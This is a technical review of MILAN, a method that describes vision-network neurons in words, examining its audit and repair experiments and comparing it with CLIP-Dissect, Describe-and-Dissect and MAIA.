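Accuracy fell faster than in the random trials when Hernandez and colleagues began with the neurons whose descriptions had the most adjectives or prepositions. It fell less when they began with the neurons whose descriptions had the most nouns. It fell much more slowly than in the random trials when they began with the neurons with the highest values of D. They conclude that neurons for attributes and relations are relatively important to the classifier, and that neurons combining dissimilar things are less important.

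However, a neuron's layer alone could explain these results. Neurons described with adjectives are most common in early layers, those described with prepositions in middle layers, and those with a high D in late layers. ResNet18's early layers are also much narrower than its late ones, so deleting the same number of neurons removes a larger share of an early layer.

| Layer | Neurons | Share of the layer lost if all 20 deletions fall in it |
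|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 64 | 31% |
| Block 1 | 64 | 31% |
| Block 2 | 128 | 16% |
| Block 3 | 256 | 8% |
| Block 4 | 512 | 4% |

Deleting neurons in random order removes about 2% of every layer at each step. An order that begins with adjectives takes more from the narrow early layers, on which all later layers depend. An order that begins with a high D takes more from the wide last block, where the remaining neurons can probably compensate. The first order should therefore do more damage than a random one, and the second less, even if the wording of a neuron's description were unrelated to its importance within its layer. Hernandez and colleagues show how the scores vary between layers, but their random trials do not control for this variation, as deleting the top 2% of each layer separately would have done.

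D also depends on description length. A two-word description has one pair of words to compare and a five-word description has ten, so the largest distance tends to grow with length. One of the paper's reviewers read its chart as showing that descriptions become longer and grammatically more complex in late layers. *SC4ANM* (2025), a study of predicting the novelty of academic papers, reprints the review. If the reviewer was right, D may be higher in late layers partly because the descriptions there are longer.

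How often a neuron is active could matter too. A colour detector probably responds to many pictures, so setting it to zero disturbs the network on many of them. A detector for dog faces and cupcakes is inactive on most pictures, so setting it to zero should change little.

Errors in the descriptions affect this experiment surprisingly little. MILAN mistook one neuron's brass instruments for flutes, but the wrong noun did not change the number of verbs in the description, and the neuron was among the first deleted for having a description with many verbs. False descriptions with the right parts of speech could therefore have produced the same ranking, so the ranking is poor evidence that MILAN's descriptions are true.

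Hernandez and colleagues then tried to cause errors in the classifier using one neuron with a high D, following a method from Mu and Andreas. MILAN's description of the neuron included both animals and vehicles. The neuron is in the last block, so it connects directly to the output layer, and its weights strongly favour the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". They took three validation pictures without animals or vehicles and pasted in animals and vehicles cut from other pictures. When they pasted in a military vehicle, the classifier labelled the picture "amphibian", which they present as an error where a vehicle produces an animal's label.

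This example is weaker than it looks, because ImageNet's "amphibian" class contains amphibious vehicles, while frogs and salamanders have their own classes. The classifier therefore mistook one kind of vehicle for another, a fairly ordinary error. The neuron may still combine animals with vehicles, since it also favours "hermit crab", but this picture doesn't show that. Even a clear success with one hand-picked neuron would be little evidence about the others with a high D.

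The reviewer also asked whether MILAN could find the neurons behind such errors and edit the network to improve it. Hernandez and colleagues edited a network, but they chose neurons based on what the neurons' descriptions mentioned, without using D.

### Looking for face neurons in anonymised models

The second experiment was an audit of models trained on a version of ImageNet in which all faces had been blurred for privacy. Ideally, these models would have no neurons that respond to faces. The creators of the blurred dataset had released 12 such models with different architectures. Hernandez and colleagues compared them with models from torchvision, a public software library, that had been trained on ordinary ImageNet.

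The audit had three steps:

1. They used MILAN to describe the same subset of convolutional neurons in the blurred and ordinary models. The exemplar sets contained only unblurred pictures.
2. They searched the descriptions for the words "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth".
3. They looked at the exemplars of every neuron that the search had found, and counted those that were selective for human faces.

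They found 213 face neurons in the ordinary models and 142 in those trained on images with blurred faces, or about 18 and 12 per model. Blurring was associated with a third fewer face neurons.

The manual check removes false alarms, since the search words also occur in descriptions such as "dog noses" or "animal heads", though what counts as "selective for human faces" is a matter of judgement. Nobody checked neurons whose descriptions lacked a search word, so any face neuron that MILAN described as "people", "women" or "hair" would have been missed, and both counts are probably too low.

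If MILAN missed some face neurons in the blurred models, the true count would be higher than 142, so the main finding would still hold. But the comparison between the two kinds of model could change if MILAN missed more neurons in one kind than in the other. The first row of this table assumes the published counts are complete, and the detection rates in the other rows are invented.

| Found in ordinary models | Found in blurred models | True number, ordinary | True number, blurred | Reduction |
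|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 213 | 142 | 33% |
| 60% | 60% | 355 | 237 | 33% |
| 70% | 50% | 304 | 284 | 7% |
| 50% | 70% | 426 | 203 | 52% |

The case in the third row is plausible. A model trained on few clear faces might have neurons that respond to faces along with hair, skin or hats, and MILAN would be less likely to use the word "face" for those. The experiment did not estimate either rate, though people could have estimated both by checking a random sample of neurons whose descriptions contained none of the search words.

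The two groups of models also came from different sources, so differences in training other than the blurring may have affected the counts. The comparison would have been cleaner if the same people had trained both groups with the same settings, one on blurred pictures and the other on unblurred ones.

The reason the blurred models have face neurons is less clear. In MIT News, Evan Hernandez said that these models "have never seen a human face before". That is probably a little too strong, since any face that the blurring missed would still be in the training data. It also contains many animal faces, because ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog. A neuron that learned to detect dogs' faces, or blurred ovals above shoulders, could respond to a clear human face the first time it is shown one. The audit shows that the neurons respond to faces, but not that the models used them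 for anything during training or that anyone could recover a person's identity from them.

Hernandez and colleagues also report that several of these neurons appear to respond more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces, and conclude that blurring does not stop models from learning specific features for such attributes. Their evidence is the 15 pictures that activate each neuron most. These can suggest a preference, but they also depend on which faces are in the collection and on their lighting, pose and background. Establishing a preference for a demographic group would require measuring the neuron's activation on faces that differ in group but are otherwise similar. The researchers are more careful in the paper's caption, where they note that the preference is not exclusive, and Hernandez told MIT News that demographic sensitivity was a hypothesis.

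Two versions of the paper's abstract differ on this point. The team posted the preprint on 26 January 2022 and revised it on 18 April. The online listing for the revised version of *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* mentions only "neurons sensitive to human faces". So does the conference's page, which uses the shorter title *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Features*. But the abstract printed in the revised paper still refers to "protected categories like race and gender". The team may have corrected the wording in some places and not in others. The experiment supports only the wording about faces.

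### Removing neurons that respond to text

The third experiment comes closest to testing whether MILAN's descriptions of neurons are accurate. It concerns spurious correlations, features that predict the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Hernandez and colleagues mention models that classify an apple as an iPod if it has "iPod" written on it. They built a small dataset to produce the same weakness.

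The dataset has ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 training pictures each. Half of the training pictures in every class have the class name written in the top-left corner, so a classifier could learn to read the label and ignore the object. The test set has 100 pictures per class, each with a randomly chosen and usually wrong class name in the corner. A new ResNet18 trained on this data classified 69.9% of pictures correctly when there were no misleading labels, but only 58.8% of the test set.

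They described 1,024 of the network's neurons with MILAN and selected the 300 (29%) whose descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter". They then deleted each of these neurons on its own and measured how much accuracy dropped on validation pictures, which, like the training pictures, had correct text labels or none. Next, they deleted the text neurons one after another, starting with those that mattered least to validation accuracy, and tracked accuracy on the misleading test set.

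As a control, they sorted all the neurons by the same measure, whatever their descriptions, and deleted them in that order.

| Neurons deleted | Accuracy with random labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | – |
| 8 text neurons | 61.9% | 3.1 points |
| 13 text neurons | 63.7% | 4.9 points |
| Least important of all neurons | Below 59.8% | Less than 1 point |

The control rules out the explanation that deleting almost any unimportant neurons would have helped. If MILAN had assigned the word "text" more or less at random, the 300 selected neurons should have behaved much like the rest. They did not, which is good evidence that the descriptions carry information about what the neurons do in the network.

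A gain of 4.9 points is about 49 more correct answers in 1,000 test pictures, and it closes 44% of the gap to 69.9%. This gain is somewhat inflated because Hernandez and colleagues used results on the misleading pictures to settle on 13 as the number of neurons. People repairing a real classifier usually have no such pictures, so the researchers also tried a rule based only on validation accuracy, stopping just before that accuracy began to fall for good. This gave eight neurons and a gain of 3.1 points, or 28% of the gap. That is the fairer estimate of what the method can do in practice, although it comes from a single trained network.

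The order of deletion probably limited the gain. Half of the validation pictures carried the correct class name, so a neuron that helped the classifier read the name would have raised validation accuracy, counted as important and come late in the order. The method therefore started with text neurons that contributed little, and may never have reached the ones most responsible for the problem before the deletions did other damage. Ranking neurons on validation pictures without any writing would have avoided this.

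A repair can also be partial because one neuron can serve two purposes. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) examined classifiers of skin lesions whose training pictures included coloured patches unrelated to the disease. Some neurons responded only to the patches, some only to the lesion, and others to both. Deleting a neuron that responds to both removes useful information along with the shortcut. If some of ResNet18's text neurons also responded to parts of the objects, deleting all the text neurons would also remove information about those objects.

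It is also uncertain how many of the 300 were really text neurons. Hernandez and colleagues report a manual check for the face audit but not for this list, and they take the list's length as confirmation that the network devoted much of its capacity to text. A search for "text" would also find "texture" unless they restricted it to whole words. MILAN may also apply the label too freely, since *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) reports that it labelled 168 of 512 neurons in a CLIP model as "text". The gain from deleting 13 neurons does not show whether the other 287 descriptions were right. Testing a random sample of the 300 on the same pictures with and without writing would have given an error rate.

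Such a test would also have been a simpler way to find the neurons. Hernandez and colleagues knew the shortcut was text in a corner because they had put it there, so they could have selected neurons whose activation changed when the text appeared. They did not compare MILAN with this method. Descriptions should be more useful when nobody knows what the shortcut is and a person reads through them looking for something that shouldn't matter. The experiment did not test that situation, since the researchers chose the search words knowing what the shortcut was.

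Later researchers have pursued the same goal without describing neurons. *NeuronTune* (2025) compares each neuron's activations on pictures the model classifies correctly with those on pictures it misclassifies to identify neurons affected by a spurious correlation, then suppresses them while tuning the model. Researchers don't have to guess what the correlation is, but they also don't learn what it is, as they would from a good description.

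### Use by other researchers

Few researchers outside the original team seem to have used MILAN to answer a question of their own. The one clear example by late 2026 is from Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*. They wanted to explain single decisions of a classifier to ordinary users, and used MILAN's original code as one part of a longer process:

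1. For a given picture, a method called layer-wise relevance propagation traces the classifier's answer back through the network and gives each neuron a share of the responsibility. They keep the ten neurons with the highest shares.
2. MILAN describes these ten neurons.
3. They divide the picture into a grid of nine cells and note where each neuron was strongly active.
4. GPT-4, a large language model, turns the descriptions and positions into a short paragraph.

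For a picture of a lake, for example, the explanation is that the model chose "lakeside" because it detected water in the lower half, mountains in the upper half and walkways at the bottom. The method was applied to a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet and compared with two systems that write explanations without examining the classifier's neurons. These were Show, Attend and Tell, the captioning model on which MILAN's captioner is based, and NLX-GPT, which combines an image encoder with a language model.

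Ten people, including five researchers in explainable AI, rated 300 pairs of pictures and explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. Other tests measured what happened when people acted on the explanations. In one, people covered the parts of a picture that the explanation mentioned, up to half of the picture's area. In another, people read an explanation and chose up to five neurons from a list of MILAN's descriptions, and the researchers switched those neurons off.

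| Measure | Show, Attend and Tell | NLX-GPT | With MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing (1–5) | 2.08 | 2.25 | 3.07 |
| Insight into the decision (1–5) | 1.94 | 2.21 | 3.17 |
| Ease of understanding (1–5) | 4.32 | 3.65 | 3.71 |
| Answer changed after covering parts of the picture | 50% | 60% | 88% |
| Answer changed after switching off neurons | 20% | 19% | 66% |

The last row mostly supports the method that chose the neurons, even though it looks like strong support for MILAN. The explanation and the list used the same descriptions, so someone who read that the model had detected "clocks and other gauges" could find one of the ten influential neurons by searching the list for that phrase, even if the phrase was wrong. If MILAN had labeled the neuron "sandwiches" in both places, and GPT-4 had repeated the word, the reader would have found the same neuron and the classifier's answer would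 have changed just as often.

The results for the other two systems are more relevant to whether the descriptions are true. Their explanations contained none of MILAN's phrases, so readers had to choose neurons by meaning, such as a neuron described as "water" for a picture of the sea. Switching off the chosen neurons changed about a fifth of the answers. Wojciechowski and colleagues do not report the effect of switching off neurons picked at random from the same list, so it is unclear whether that is a good result.

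Having people cover parts of the picture is a somewhat better test, because they had to find the described things in the image. But the explanations with MILAN also gave positions, which come from the neurons' activations and would be right even if the descriptions were wrong. These explanations were also longer, which may have led people to cover more of the picture.

The ratings have a different problem, because GPT-4 was instructed to leave out descriptions that don't fit the predicted class, such as "animal heads" for the class "dentist", and never to mention that it had done so. This makes the explanations more convincing by hiding cases where MILAN was wrong or the classifier relied on something strange, which are the cases a user needs to see to find the classifier's mistakes. For a picture of a volcano, GPT-4 kept the description "gusher of water" and added that it could be interpreted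 as lava. A reader can't tell whether the neuron responds to lava or whether the description is bad and GPT-4 reinterpreted it to fit the class.

Some vague descriptions also remained. "Items with straight features" appears in the explanations for a lake, a cradle and a library, and "the indent in an hourglass shape" appears in those for a cradle and a wall clock. Wojciechowski and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are only as faithful as MILAN's descriptions and the selection of neurons, both of which are sometimes incorrect.

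Most other work that mentions MILAN uses it for comparison or studies it directly. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* and *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) compare its descriptions with those from their own methods. Dani and colleagues reused its dataset, and Fauzulhaq and colleagues modified its captioner. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023) builds on its code to examine how stable the descriptions are. None of these papers uses MILAN's descriptions to learn more about a model.

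Researchers have applied the idea of describing single units in words more widely than MILAN itself. *AND* (2024) describes neurons in audio networks and cites MILAN as earlier work. In neuroscience, *BrainSCUBA* (2023) and *LaVCa* (2025) caption voxels, small volumes of the brain whose activity a scanner records while people look at pictures. Both use captioning tools other than MILAN's. LaVCa first finds the pictures that should activate a voxel most, which closely resembles how MILAN builds its exemplar sets. It then captions those pictures and summarises the captions with a language model.

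*Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) suggests researchers might avoid MILAN because it needs a trained captioner, its performance can drop on networks unlike those it learned from, and its dataset covers only 1,200 transformer neurons, which the paper puts at 4% of the MLP neurons. The objection about transformers is only partly convincing, since MILAN matched human descriptions about as well on the transformer DINO as on unseen convolutional networks. The dependence on annotations is a more serious obstacle. *CoSy* likewise concludes that the need for a specially collected dataset limits MILAN's use on other tasks. For example, auditing a model for medical scans would probably require first paying people who understand scans to describe thousands of neurons.

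## Describing neurons without human annotations, 2022–2024

Oikarinen and Weng introduced CLIP-Dissect, which needs no human descriptions of neurons, in the same year as MILAN. It ranks words by the same weighted PMI as MILAN but takes the probabilities from CLIP, which OpenAI had already trained on pairs of images and texts. Later methods had large language models write the descriptions. Several of these papers compare their methods with MILAN, so they also test its descriptions on measures other than similarity to its own annotations.

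### How CLIP-Dissect scores a word

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and texts into vectors of the same length. Training on batches of paired images and texts raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own text, and lowers the image's similarity to the other texts in the batch. After training, CLIP can sort images into categories it wasn't trained on by comparing each image with the category names and picking the closest.

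To describe a neuron, the method in *CLIP-Dissect* needs probe images, which can be unlabelled, and a list of candidate words. Oikarinen and Weng mostly use the 20,000 most common English words. The calculation has five steps:

1. Compare every probe image x with every word t in CLIP, and turn the similarities s(x, t) into probabilities. The constant a controls how far the best-matching words stand out:

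   p(t|x) = exp(a s(x, t)) / Σ exp(a s(x, u)), summing over all words u in the list

2. Run the images through the network, average the neuron's activation map to get one number per image, and take the images with the highest averages as the exemplar set B.
3. Multiply the word's probabilities for these images:

   p(t|B) = Π p(t|x), over all images x in B

4. Do the same for all n neurons in the layer, and use the average as the prior:

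   p(t) = (1/n) Σ p(t|Bⱼ), summing over the layer's neurons j

5. Label the neuron with the word that has the highest log p(t|B) − λ log p(t).

The product in step 3 stands for the probability that every image in B shows the concept, so one odd image can ruin the score of an otherwise good word. It is also unclear how many images B should contain, since the right number may differ between neurons. Oikarinen and Weng's preferred version, SoftWPMI, gives each image a probability q(x) of belonging to the exemplar set, and replaces p(t|x) in the product with

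1 − q(x) (1 − p(t|x))

When q(x) = 1, this factor is p(t|x), and when q(x) = 0, it is 1, so the image has no effect. In practice, q falls linearly from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for the rest. Keeping q below 1 limits how much a single image can lower a word's score. However badly an image fits the word, its factor cannot fall below 1 − q(x), which is 0.002 for the top image and 0.03 for the hundredth.

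In this invented example with three images, the first two show dogs and the third shows a cat.

| Word and method | Image 1 (q = 0.998) | Image 2 (q = 0.984) | Image 3 (q = 0.97) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog", ordinary | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |
| "animal", ordinary | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| "dog", SoftWPMI | 0.501 | 0.410 | 0.030 | 0.0062 |
| "animal", SoftWPMI | 0.102 | 0.114 | 0.049 | 0.0006 |

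The cat makes "animal" ten times as probable as "dog" with the ordinary product, but with SoftWPMI "dog" is about ten times as probable as "animal", before accounting for the prior.

### What each prior penalises

MILAN's prior is a language model of the annotators' text, so it penalises phrases that people often wrote about the seed models, regardless of how many neurons those phrases fit in the layer being described. CLIP-Dissect's prior penalises words that fit many neurons in that layer. Suppose that "bird" fits 250 of a layer's 500 neurons equally well and the others not at all. Then p("bird") is half the word's probability for any one of those 250 neurons, and its PMI for each of them is log 2, or about 0.7. If "beak" fits only five neurons, its PMI for each of them is log 100, or about 4.6.

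Such a prior would take a lot of computation with MILAN's captioner, but CLIP-Dissect calculates the probability for each image-word pair once and reuses it for all neurons.

The layer average also makes it safe to rely more heavily on PMI. Since the neuron itself is one of the n neurons in the average, p(t) cannot be smaller than p(t|B)/n. With λ = 1, the score therefore cannot exceed log n, which is 7.6 for a layer of 2,048 neurons. MILAN's score has no such limit, so garbled phrases can get very high scores. CLIP-Dissect also avoids garbled phrases because its list contains only real words. These differences are probably why Oikarinen and Weng could use λ = 0.6 for ordinary weighted PMI and λ = 1 for SoftWPMI, when MILAN needed 0.2.

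With a purely relative score, a word that fits a neuron poorly can be chosen if it fits the other neurons even worse. A neuron's label can also change when its neighbours change, even if the neuron behaves as before.

But the relative score can also identify concepts that are missing from the probe images. Oikarinen and Weng described output neurons using CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures that they say contains no dogs or birds. The method still found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because the herons' names fitted these pictures slightly better than they fitted other neurons' pictures. MILAN would be unlikely to do this, since its captioner learned to write what people see in the images. However, a reader who sees "heron" next to pictures of dolphins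 cannot tell whether it is a good inference or a mistake without already knowing the answer.

### Tests on neurons with known answers

The last layer of an image classifier has one neuron per class, so the right description of each of these neurons is its class name. Oikarinen and Weng used these known answers to compare four ways of scoring words on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They gave CLIP-Dissect the 1,000 class names as its word list and counted how often it chose the right one. Each column shows the results for a different set of probe images.

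| Scoring rule | CIFAR-100 | Broden | ImageNet | ImageNet and Broden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 8.5% | 5.7% | 15.9% | 11.4% | 10.4% |
| Rank reorder | 36.3% | 57.5% | 89.8% | 89.9% | 68.4% |
| Weighted PMI | 23.8% | 47.1% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 61.2% |
| SoftWPMI | 46.2% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 76.8% |

Cosine similarity compares the neuron's activations with CLIP's similarity scores over all the probe images. Oikarinen and Weng think it does badly because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Weighted PMI uses only the top 28 images, so its large lead over cosine similarity may come mostly from ignoring the rest. Rank reorder supports this reading. Using the top 5% of images, it rearranges the neuron's activations to match CLIP's ranking of the images for a word and measures how much this changes them. It has no prior, yet it beats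 weighted PMI on average accuracy, though weighted PMI is slightly ahead on average similarity to the class name with the 20,000-word list, at 0.448 to 0.426. The table doesn't include weighted PMI with λ = 0, which would allow a direct test of the prior.

SoftWPMI is clearly the best of the four. It leads weighted PMI by 22 to 23 points on CIFAR-100 and Broden, but by only 8 on ImageNet. This fits the reason for introducing it. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures of each class, enough to fill a set of 28, but the other collections may have few or none, in which case the set includes unrelated pictures. However, SoftWPMI also uses more images and different values of a and λ, so graded membership may not explain the whole lead. Oikarinen and Weng chose the settings for weighted PMI by their results on ResNet-50's output neurons, so weighted PMI's accuracy here is somewhat optimistic.

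They compared CLIP-Dissect with the older methods on the same 1,000 neurons, measuring how similar each description was to the class name.

| Method | Word list | CLIP similarity | MPNet similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden labels | 0.693 | 0.295 |
| MILAN | None | 0.708 | 0.279 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden labels | 0.739 | 0.420 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 20,000 common words | 0.790 | 0.526 |

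The MPNet column is more trustworthy because CLIP-Dissect might have an advantage when the scoring also uses CLIP. On the MPNet measure, MILAN comes last, slightly behind Network Dissection. CLIP-Dissect is well ahead even when limited to Network Dissection's vocabulary.

The test suits MILAN badly, however. An output neuron produces a single number per image, so there is no activation map to make a mask from. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* leaves MILAN out of a similar test for this reason. In Oikarinen and Weng's test, MILAN presumably described whole pictures, although its training examples all had highlighted regions. Bai and colleagues also point out that a word list can contain the class name or something close to it, whereas MILAN has to compose its answer. They therefore compared MILAN only with their own method, which also composes its descriptions. MILAN still lost by a wide margin,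 so the lack of a word list cannot be its only disadvantage.

MILAN also did poorly on a hidden layer, where masks are available. For each image, Oikarinen and Weng found the neuron in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer that contributed most to the predicted class. They guessed the image's class by choosing the class name most similar to that neuron's description. The guess was right for 10.3% of images with CLIP-Dissect's descriptions, 3.4% with Network Dissection's and 2.3% with MILAN's. Random guessing would get 0.1%, so MILAN's descriptions carry some information about the class. High scores are impossible on this test because the most influential neuron often detects something other than the class. The test also rewards descriptions that resemble class names, and MILAN tends to write broader phrases.

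In Oikarinen and Weng's examples of neurons with clear concepts, MILAN did worse when its annotations came only from networks trained on ImageNet or only from networks trained on Places365. In a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, the version trained only on ImageNet networks described a neuron for buses as "vehicles", and it missed more neurons or described them too broadly. In ResNet-50, the version trained only on Places365 networks had trouble with concepts such as spiders, which scene photographs seldom show. These are selected examples, but they illustrate a drawback of learning from annotations. Improving MILAN's vocabulary means paying people to describe more neurons, while CLIP-Dissect users can change its vocabulary by editing a text file.

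CLIP-Dissect is also faster. On the same hardware, it took 3 minutes 50 seconds to describe the 3,904 neurons in five layers of ResNet-50, compared with 55 minutes 30 seconds for MILAN, more than 4 hours for Network Dissection and more than 14 hours for Compositional Explanations. But MILAN still takes a little under a second per neuron, which is fast enough for most purposes, and the time and money spent collecting annotations matter more than this difference in speed.

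### Phrases and masks

MILAN keeps an advantage over CLIP-Dissect because it can write phrases such as "the area on top of the line", an example from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, while CLIP-Dissect normally chooses one word. Oikarinen and Weng tried combining pairs of words from the 100 best for each neuron, but the results were promising but inconsistent, and a pair of words still cannot express "on top of".

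MILAN also uses masks that show which part of each image activates the neuron, whereas CLIP-Dissect receives only the neuron's average activation on each image. This limitation matters most in early layers. CLIP-Dissect labelled one neuron "zebra" when it probably detects stripes, and missed that another responds to white backgrounds. It also gave the label "underwater" to a neuron that probably detects blue, though human annotators made the same mistake even with the masks. MILAN, despite using masks, missed that one neuron in an early layer of ResNet-152 responds to text, which CLIP-Dissect correctly identified.

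CLIP-Dissect does not need human annotations, but it still depends on training data because it works only on images and concepts that CLIP handles well. Oikarinen and Weng mention astronomical images as a case where it would likely fail. For medical scans, a user would need a version of CLIP trained on scans and reports, which is probably easier to obtain than thousands of descriptions of neurons.

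### Crowd ratings of Describe-and-Dissect

*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) lists MILAN as the first method to describe vision neurons with a generative language model, followed by Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA. Bai and colleagues designed Describe-and-Dissect to write phrases like MILAN, but without training a captioner. It adds crops of the most active regions to the probe images, captions the images that most activate the neuron with BLIP, an existing captioning model, and uses the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo to summarise the captions into five candidate descriptions. It then generates ten pictures of each candidate with Stable Diffusion and chooses a candidate whose pictures activate the neuron strongly and resemble the original images.

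The second stage replaces mutual information with a small experiment on the neuron. Bai and colleagues found that this stage raised human ratings only from 3.84 to 3.97 out of 5, so most of the method's quality seems to come from the captioning model and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

They then asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate descriptions of 800 neurons in ResNet-50 and 200 in ResNet-18. Three workers looked at each neuron's top ten images, rated four descriptions from 1 to 5 for how accurately they described most of the images, and chose the best one.

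| Method | ResNet-50, mean rating | ResNet-50, chosen as best | ResNet-18, mean rating | ResNet-18, chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.6% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.14 | 54.7% |

MILAN's rating of about 3.2 is a weaker endorsement than it appears, because words that Oikarinen and Weng picked at random from their list averaged 2.61 in a separate crowd study. If the two groups of workers used the scale similarly, MILAN's descriptions scored about 0.6 points higher than random words, and Describe-and-Dissect's scored about 1.5 points higher.

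The choice of images probably lowered MILAN's score. Workers saw the images with the highest average activation, which is how Describe-and-Dissect and CLIP-Dissect rank them. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that ranking by peak activation, as in MILAN's training data, would probably have suited MILAN better. Workers may have marked down some MILAN descriptions that were true of a different set of images. This seems unlikely to explain a gap of nearly a whole point, since CLIP-Dissect also finished far behind Describe-and-Dissect despite using the same ranking.

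Such ratings show whether a description fits the top images, which is only part of whether it is true of the neuron. They also do little to discourage vague descriptions, because a broad phrase can accurately describe all ten images. Describe-and-Dissect gives labels such as "patterned items" when a neuron has no clear concept.

Even so, the workers clearly distinguished between methods that had nearly tied on similarity to MILANNOTATIONS, so similarity to the annotations does not measure everything people value in a description.

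Bai and colleagues also tested whether someone could use the descriptions to find a neuron for a particular purpose. They took classes from three other datasets, searched the last block of ResNet-50 for the neuron whose description was closest to each class name, and used that neuron's average activation to pick out images of the class. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random image of the class activates the neuron more than a random image of something else. Random guessing gives 0.5.

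| Dataset | MILAN | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.591 | 0.704 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.651 | 0.740 |
| Places365 | 0.650 | 0.709 |

This is better evidence than the ratings, because a description scores well only if the neuron responds to what it names. MILAN is above chance on all three datasets but clearly behind. Bai and colleagues suspect its descriptions are too generic to single out a good neuron. When several neurons shared the best-matching description, the researchers averaged their results, so a method that gives several neurons the same description gets no benefit from the best neuron in the group.

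### A third of CLIP's neurons labelled "text"

In *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, MILAN gave the same label, "text", to 168 of 512 neurons. The neurons come from the last layer of CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder, a model absent from MILAN's training data.

The paper's own method collects each neuron's top 100 images from a million web pictures and keeps the 36 most alike. It arranges these in a grid and prompts GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, to describe what they have in common. The word "text" appeared about 50 times in GPT-4V's descriptions and more than 175 times in MILAN's. For many of the neurons MILAN labelled "text", GPT-4V's descriptions gave the particular word that activated the neuron or the kind of source the text came from, such as video games.

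Many of MILAN's labels may therefore be true but too broad. Reading the text in an image helps CLIP match the image with its caption, so many CLIP neurons plausibly respond to particular words, which MILAN's encoder probably cannot tell apart. The count does not show how many of the 168 labels are false. GPT-4V also had an easier task, because the selection step removes pictures that don't resemble the rest. Its description may therefore cover only one of several things that activate a neuron.

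The result also shows a drawback of MILAN's fixed prior. Suppose the prior were instead an average over the layer. If "text" fitted 168 of the 512 neurons equally well and no others, its PMI would be log(512/168), or about 1.1, while a description that fitted only one neuron could score up to log 512, or about 6.2. CLIP-Dissect's scoring rule would therefore strongly favour a more specific label if its word list had one.

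### MAIA

All these methods except Describe-and-Dissect describe a neuron from its responses to a fixed set of images. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, including Hernandez and other members of MILAN's team, introduced MAIA in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024). MAIA runs a series of experiments on a neuron. GPT-4V writes short programs that retrieve the 15 images that activate the neuron most, generate new pictures or edit existing ones, and measure the neuron's response. For example, it can replace a dog with a lion in an otherwise similar picture. GPT-4V revises its hypotheses after each experiment and finally writes a description.

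Rott Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA with MILAN on 100 neurons from each of three models: ResNet-152, DINO and the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. Eight interpretability researchers also described a quarter of the neurons, using the same tools as MAIA.

To score a neuron's three descriptions, GPT-4 wrote prompts for seven related and seven unrelated pictures for each description. A second instance of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts from the combined pool that fitted each description best and the seven that fitted it worst. The researchers made the pictures with an image generator and measured how strongly they activated the neuron. The table shows the average activation on the best-matching pictures minus the average on the worst-matching ones.

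| Model | MILAN | MAIA | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 − 1.42 = 1.57 | 3.50 − 1.33 = 2.17 | 4.15 − 1.34 = 2.81 |
| DINO | 1.03 − (−0.32) = 1.35 | 1.93 − (−0.22) = 2.15 | 1.97 − (−0.23) = 2.20 |
| CLIP | 2.79 − 1.74 = 1.05 | 3.41 − 1.75 = 1.66 | 3.29 − 1.89 = 1.40 |

(For MAIA on DINO, the paper prints an average of 0.54 for the worst-matching pictures, but its own figures for the separate layers average −0.22.)

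MILAN's descriptions predicted the neurons' behaviour on new pictures to some extent in all three models, with a gap 63% to 72% as large as MAIA's. The shared pool of prompts may slightly inflate MILAN's results, because a vague description can be matched with good prompts that GPT-4 wrote for a more precise one.

Nearly all of MAIA's advantage on ResNet-152 comes from the last block, where the pictures that best matched its descriptions produced an average activation of 7.10, compared with 5.41 for MILAN. The two methods performed almost equally in the three earlier blocks. In the first two blocks, no method's descriptions predicted activation well, and neither did the researchers' own. The pictures that best matched the researchers' descriptions activated the neurons slightly less than the pictures that matched them worst.

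Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 artificial neurons to detect things they had specified, so they knew the correct description of each. Some neurons detected a single thing, some either of two things, and some one thing only in the presence of another, such as a dog with a leash. People then judged which of two descriptions was closer to the correct one. They preferred MAIA's to MILAN's 73% of the time and the researchers' to MILAN's 83% of the time, while MAIA's and the researchers' were nearly even, at 53% to 47%. MILAN did worse even though the correct descriptions came from MILANNOTATIONS, its own training data.

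MAIA's advantage over MILAN may come from its experiments or from its model, which is far more capable than MILAN's small LSTM. When Rott Shaham and colleagues restricted MAIA to either the top images from the dataset or generated images, it did worse than with both, which suggests that the experiments help. They did not compare it with GPT-4V captioning the top images once, which would have separated the two explanations. MAIA still needs supervision because it tends to look for confirmation of its first idea and to draw conclusions from a few images.

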